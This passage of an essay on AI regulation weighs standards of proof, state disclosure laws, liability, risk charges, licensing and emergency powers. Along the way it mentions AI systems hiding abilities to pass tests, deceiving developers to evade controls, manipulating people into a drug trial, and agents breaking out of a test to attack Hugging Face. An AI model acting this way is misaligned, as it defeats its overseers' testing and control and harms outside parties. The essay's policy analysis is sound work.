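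A developer would find it hard to get below the limit by testing. Suppose experts initially put the chance that a new system is dangerous at 1 per cent. A safe system passes their test 95 per cent of the time, while a dangerous one passes 20 per cent of the time by hiding its abilities. If the system passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls to about 0.2 per cent, still twice the limit. A second test that was equally good and independent of the first would bring it below 0.05 per cent, but a system that could pass one test by hiding its abilities could probably pass the other the same way.

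The probability of disaster needed to justify restricting AI also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone now alive will die anyway unless advanced AI finds a way to prevent it. If so, wrongly banning AI for ever would lead to about as many deaths as wrongly permitting it, and a permanent ban would be justified only if the probability of disaster were above 50 per cent. A one-year delay, which on this view would lead to about 60 million deaths, would need a probability of only about 0.74 per cent. But Decker has no evidence that AI would abolish death, and anyone who dismisses extinction as speculation should doubt that claim at least as much.

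The probability of disaster must also be higher to justify a restriction that might fail. If the restriction would prevent only one disaster in ten, the threshold in the original example rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent.

Setting the standard of proof by how harmful mistakes would be leads back to the expected-harm reading. In the earlier example, extinction would take 8,000 times as many lives as a year's delay to medical progress. The formula then gives a threshold of 1 in 8,001, almost exactly the break-even point found by multiplying probability by severity. So people who refuse to let a tiny probability of a vast harm justify coercion can't consistently use this method to choose a standard of proof.

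Supporters of the threshold reading could keep it by requiring the government to show that the risk is more likely than not to exceed a fixed minimum, such as 1 in 1,000. A court could apply that rule without putting a value on anybody's losses. But they would have to explain why "more likely than not", a standard that suits disputes over unpaid bills, is also right when one mistake causes a year's delay and the other kills eight billion people.

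### What would a reasonable person believe?

American courts generally judge a claim of self-defence by whether a reasonable person in the defender's position would have believed that force was necessary, not by whether the attack would actually have come. A woman who knocks down a man pointing a realistic toy gun at her has a good defence, although she was never in danger. By the same test, a government could be right to stop an AI project that would in fact have been harmless. It would need evidence that would convince a reasonable outsider, which is more than an official's private fears but less than certainty.

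Under the law of self-defence, no court would excuse a man for shooting a stranger on a one-in-a-thousand chance that the stranger was reaching for a gun. If the stranger was unarmed, the shooting killed an innocent person, which is as bad as the murder it was meant to prevent. When the losses on each side are equal, the formula requires a probability above 50 per cent, far above the 0.1 per cent standard. The man would need much weaker grounds to step behind a wall, or even to grip the stranger's wrist. Delaying an AI company's product is closer to gripping a wrist than to shooting someone.

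Self-defense law has traditionally also required the attack to be imminent. This is usually sensible, because someone who faces a more distant threat can leave or call the police. But it works badly for a captive whose kidnapper intends to kill her on Friday if her only chance to overpower him is on Monday. A government worried about AI has no police to call, so it should ask whether it is in the captive's position. A reasonable person would wait for better evidence if it were safe to do so. But if AI might soon become too capable for anyone to control, waiting could mean losing the last chance to act.

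A reasonable person would also consider who is giving the warning. Companies have an incentive to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, because investors may sue over a risk they omit. So a sentence about extinction in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence by itself. The same warning is harder to discount when it comes from researchers who have no legal reason to give it, including some who helped build the systems.

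## How much coercion would a given risk permit?

A law that makes a company publish its safety tests takes away far less liberty than a law that closes the company, so it should need less justification. In the earlier examples, compulsory safety tests caused 1,000 deaths and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, so they would be worthwhile if the risk was above 1 in 800,000. A year's delay that cut the risk by the same proportion but caused a million deaths would be worthwhile only if the risk was above 1 in 800. Someone who put the risk at 1 in 10,000 should therefore support the tests and oppose the delay.

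Supporters of the threshold reading can accept this too, by setting a low minimum probability for requiring disclosure and a much higher one for a ban. Neither side can sensibly name a single probability at which coercion in general becomes permissible.

People sometimes overlook this when they say that a small risk of extinction is worth taking seriously. *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that NASA has spent $150 million a year on finding and tracking large asteroids. But tracking asteroids doesn't require coercing anyone. The comparison is a good argument for spending public money on AI safety, and perhaps for making companies share what they know, but it hardly supports a ban.

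A government could make developers disclose risks, pay for harm after they cause it, pay for risk in advance, get permission before releasing a model, or stop work. These measures run roughly from lightest to heaviest, though an enormous damages award could close a company that a licensing board would have let continue.

### Disclosure and incident reports

Three American states have chosen to require disclosure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

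*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model "will materially contribute to" a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

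New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also uses the phrases "a foreseeable and material risk" and "more than fifty people", with the same $1 billion alternative. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same wording, with "more than 50 people". New York adopted this wording late. Its bill had earlier required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought key definitions into line with California's.

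The change of wording could matter a great deal. If "probable" means more likely than not, the earlier bill would not have covered a developer whose model had a 40 per cent chance of killing everyone. A different bill before the Illinois General Assembly uses the phrase "foreseeable and non-trivial risk", which seems to set a lower threshold than a material risk, though none of these phrases has a numerical definition.

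All three enacted definitions look most like the threshold reading, because the risk has to be material and the harm has to exceed a fixed size. A material risk of 51 deaths and an equally probable risk of eight billion deaths fall into the same category. But courts could read "material" more flexibly. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on its probability and its magnitude. If judges borrowed that test, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction might be material even if the same chance of 51 deaths was not. California and New York also declare that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which is close to the expected-harm reading.

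The laws' definitions also cover a developer whose model materially contributes to someone else's attack, so the developer need not cause the harm directly. The definitions exclude information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, so a developer isn't covered if its model only repeats what is in a library.

Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments. California gives them 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The fine for a first violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

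These duties apply once a company has used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a model, and no official has to show that the model is dangerous. The test is crude, since a more efficient developer might build something just as dangerous with fewer calculations, and California's law requires a state department to review the definition every year. Like Mill's poison register, the law puts a small burden on everyone in the trade because no one can tell in advance who will do harm.

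Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* gives the usual defence, that governments need this information to track the risks and respond to them. Ignorance is normally a reason not to coerce people, but here it helps to justify requiring reports, because they could show whether heavier restrictions are necessary. Ignorance doesn't support a ban on development in the same way, and a ban might even prolong that ignorance.

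TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Chisholm worries that large companies can absorb the expense of complying with regulations while start-ups can't. That worry is fair for many regulations, but these laws place their main duties on companies with large revenues.

Other critics think disclosure is too weak. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set those standards and to require independent audits. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says it is the first state to do so. The auditors will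 see material that companies may redact from their public reports, but their main task is to check whether a company has complied with the disclosure rules and its own framework, so a company that wrote a weak framework and followed it could pass.

The duty to report incidents has a bigger gap. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in four ways, three of which apply only after someone has been harmed. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so only the fourth definition could apply, and lawyers could spend months disputing whether escaping from an isolated test counts as deception. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, seems better because a reporting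 duty is most useful before anyone dies, and three of the bill's four definitions require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

### Paying for harm afterwards

Many libertarians would rather let people act and make them pay for any damage they cause. Chisholm argues that existing law does this for AI. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada negligent because its chatbot had invented a refund policy, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Chisholm thinks judges learn more from deciding real disputes than legislators do from imagining future ones. Because the court acts after an injury, nobody has to estimate the probability of a disaster.

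This works for refunds, but Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that it works badly for advanced AI, even when the victims are alive to sue. Under negligence law, victims generally have to show that the developer neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. If a driver hits someone, the court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether he needed to make the trip or drive such a large car. A developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the tests weren't good enough.

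Weil, a law professor, would therefore apply strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. He thinks this wouldn't stop worthwhile projects, because a company whose product did more good than harm could afford the damages. Officials also wouldn't need to know which precautions work. A company that wasn't confident in its model might wait six months for better safety tools without a regulator ordering it to.

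Strict liability still can't deal with extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. It also fails for much smaller catastrophes. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so such a policy would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. Once damages would exceed what a company can pay, it loses nothing more by risking a million deaths instead of 10,000.

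Weil proposes adding punitive damages for near misses, meaning small harms that could easily have been catastrophes. He imagines an AI system that manipulates people into joining a drug trial it runs, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and a more cunning system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something worse. The court would make the company pay for the injuries and also for the larger risk it took.

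In the interview, he gives the example of a system with a one in a million chance of wiping out humanity and a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. The first risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths and the second to 100, so at $10 million per death, the bill would be $81 billion. Even this might be too little to deter anyone, because a company that took the same risk and had no near miss would pay nothing.

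The Hugging Face attack might be a suitable case. The victim is identifiable and its losses are probably modest, but a jury could ask what OpenAI should have known about the chance of something much worse. Experts would disagree wildly about that chance, but Weil doesn't think jurors need to get it right, as long as they don't consistently set it too high or too low. This is optimistic, since jurors might be angrier with a rich company than its conduct deserved. American law would also have to change, because it normally allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and limits how far they can exceed the actual loss.

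Mill might have liked the idea. He wanted a special restriction on a man who had already been violent when drunk. Weil would likewise wait until a company had done some harm before charging it for the harm it might have done.

Whether punitive damages could deter companies from risking extinction depends on how often near misses happen. Weil reckons that if there were 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum. If that maximum were $10 billion, they could account for $10 trillion of harm, or about a million deaths. With only ten near misses, the limit would be 10,000 deaths. Accounting for eight billion deaths would require eight million near misses for every extinction, which nobody expects. Weil accepts that if near misses prove rare, governments may need to fall back on approving models in advance,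 as they do with drugs.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a formula that asks less of juries. He calls the idea foom liability, after a nickname for an AI system that suddenly improves itself beyond anyone's control. When an AI system does harm, whoever is liable owes

(*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*N*</sup>.

Here *H* is the harm done, *M* and *F* are figures that the law fixes in advance, and *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include the system improving itself, deceiving people and fighting its owners for control. If *M* and *H* are both $1 million and *F* is 2, an accident with no warning signs costs $2 million, one with three signs costs $16 million, and one with all eight costs $512 million. Companies would know the rule beforehand, and jurors couldn't pick any number they liked. But the rule doesn't base *F* on the real probability of a catastrophe,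 so legislators would argue about that probability instead of the parties in court.

### Paying for risk in advance

Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so perhaps developers should pay beforehand. The AI researcher Nate Soares calls this "apocalypse insurance". Ordinary insurance would be useless, because an insurer could sell policies against the end of the world cheaply, knowing it would never have to pay a claim. Under Soares's scheme, developers would instead pay everyone now for putting them in danger. He thinks libertarians should like this, because in his view a company takes what belongs to other people when it keeps the profits if a gamble succeeds and leaves them to bear the loss if it fails.

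One reader of the proposal worked out what it might cost, starting with the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. He valued the world at 20 years of its economic output, or $2,000 trillion if output is about $100 trillion a year. 0.38 per cent of that is $7.6 trillion, or about $100 billion a year in 77 equal payments. Divided equally, that would give each of eight billion people about $12.50 a year.

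The reader pointed out that this leaves out the value of human life. It effectively prices each person at $250,000, not much more than the $200,000 that Ford used in the popular story of the Pinto. At the $10 million that American regulators use, the payments would be 40 times higher, or $4 trillion a year. No AI company could pay that, so the charge would work as a ban.

The price also depends on whose estimate of the risk the government accepts. The 25 per cent estimate from Lohn's concerned experts would raise the price from the original $100 billion to about $6.5 trillion a year, while the 0.1 per cent estimate from his sceptics would lower it to $26 billion. Someone whose work had a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year, which could bankrupt a lone researcher over a risk that nobody can measure.

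For this reason, some libertarians distrust the scheme. Officials would be penalising people for harm they were expected to do, and whoever set the probability could use it to close down almost anything. The objection is serious, although it applies to every measure that comes before the harm, including the licensing of chemical plants. It suggests that a charge should rest on a published method that companies can challenge. A company could also evade the charge by promising to pay it from the wealth its future AI will create. The payment would exist only on paper, and everyone would be in just as much danger.

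Payment doesn't solve the problem of consent either. People differ in how much they would want for a given chance of death, and some would refuse any sum, so a government would have to set a price and make everyone accept it. More importantly for Mill's principle, a company that paid its $100 billion and carried on as before would leave bystanders in the same danger. The harm principle can support such a charge only as far as it makes developers more careful. A charge that fell when a company improved its safety would encourage care better than a fixed one.

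Soares doesn't expect any government to adopt the scheme, and favours an international shutdown of advanced AI development until people understand what they are doing.

### Licences and emergency orders

By December 2026, several bills in Congress proposed letting the federal government block AI models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them, the MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could order evaluations of advanced models and block dangerous ones. MONITOR would also require approval before any advanced model is released.

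Licensing restricts liberty more than a power to block models does, even if officials approve nearly every application. It moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the company, so a model whose safety is unclear stays off the market. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let companies challenge a blocking decision in federal court, which would help protect them from officials who acted only out of nervousness.

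To justify licensing, its supporters need to show both that AI might be dangerous and that tests can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones at least some of the time. Licensing becomes an expensive formality if every model passes and a ban if none can. A licence required only for release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

Emergency orders are narrower and leave developers alone most of the time. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer to deal with an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). Under another bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Even someone who wants strong evidence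 before coercing anybody could support using these powers once a model was visibly out of control.

The difficulty is recognising the emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises the proposals for not settling what evidence would justify a shutdown, and notes that companies may never have tested whether they can carry one out. If the triggers are vague, an official could use them against a company he disliked, or hesitate for days because he wasn't sure that the law applied. It would be better to list some events in advance, such as a model copying itself to computers outside the company. Even then, the government can act only if it learns what has happened, and OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing. Emergency powers therefore depend on duties to monitor models and report incidents.

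### Choosing the lightest measure that works

If two measures would reduce the danger equally, Mill's principle favours the one that restricts liberty less, because the extra coercion would prevent no extra harm. Usually, though, the heavier measure reduces the danger a little more. It is then useful to compare each measure with the next lighter one, rather than with doing nothing.

Suppose that compulsory tests would remove 10 per cent of the risk of extinction but cause 1,000 deaths by delaying medicines. Licensing, which would include the tests, would remove 30 per cent and cause 100,000 deaths. A one-year ban would remove 31 per cent and cause a million deaths. With these invented figures, the probability of extinction needed to justify each measure rises as the measures become stricter.

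| Step | Extra share of the risk removed | Extra lives lost | Probability of extinction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From nothing to tests | 10% | 1,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| From tests to licensing | 20% | 99,000 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| From licensing to a one-year ban | 1% | 900,000 | about 1 in 90 |

Compared with doing nothing, the ban would be worthwhile at a probability of only about 1 in 2,500. At that probability, a campaigner could truthfully say that the ban would save more lives than it lost. But licensing would achieve almost as much with a tenth of the loss, so the government should choose licensing unless the probability was above about 1 in 90. The table leaves out the value of liberty itself, and including it would raise all three figures.

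The answer changes if dangerous models can fool the inspectors, so that licences remove no more of the risk than tests do. The ban then has to be compared with tests alone, and the probability needed to justify it falls to about 1 in 1,700. Milder measures that work weaken the case for a ban, so its opponents have a strong interest in developing effective tests and safeguards.

A longer ban would have to be assessed separately, because it would give researchers more time to find a way to make AI safe but would also delay cures for longer and give foreign rivals more time to catch up. The proposed prohibition on superintelligence has no fixed end date, so its supporters would have to show that the benefits of waiting continue to outweigh the losses. A ban that expired unless legislators renewed it would at least make them review the evidence.

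### A poison that could kill everyone

Mill's rule for poisons was to keep them on sale for their innocent uses and take precautions against murder. That seems right for most uses of AI. It would be unreasonable to stop a student from using a chatbot because another customer might write a fraudulent letter with it, when the police can deal with the fraudster afterwards.

But a poisoner who bought arsenic from Mill's shopkeeper could kill only a limited number of people. Suppose the shopkeeper also sold a rust-removing powder, and a single packet could kill everyone on Earth. If he sold it to a million people and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of releasing it, the chance of extinction would be about 1 in 1,000, or eight million expected deaths. A register of buyers would not deter a murderer who was willing to die, or prevent a customer from dropping the packet by accident.

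The shopkeeper should plainly not sell the powder, but that doesn't mean nobody should be allowed to have it. Governments have agreed that only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the smallpox virus. Scientists can still study it, and the restriction denies everyone else something few of them wanted. If an AI model could help a customer start a deadly pandemic, a similar arrangement might let approved biologists use its dangerous abilities while the public used a version without them. This would preserve much of the good that Mill wanted to protect. The arrangement would fail if the company had already let people download the full model, because nobody could take back the copies.

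Restricting customers doesn't help with loss of control, since a model might escape before the company has any customers. Arsenic does harm only when somebody uses it, but for a system that might act on its own, the precautions have to start in the laboratory, with secure computers, outside inspectors and limits on what the company may train before it has shown that it can contain the result. If no precaution could make a particular kind of system safe enough, Mill's reason for allowing useful poisons would not apply to it, because nobody could use it innocently without endangering everyone else. A ban on building that kind of system could then be the least restrictive measure that worked, and people would still be free to build and use weaker ones.
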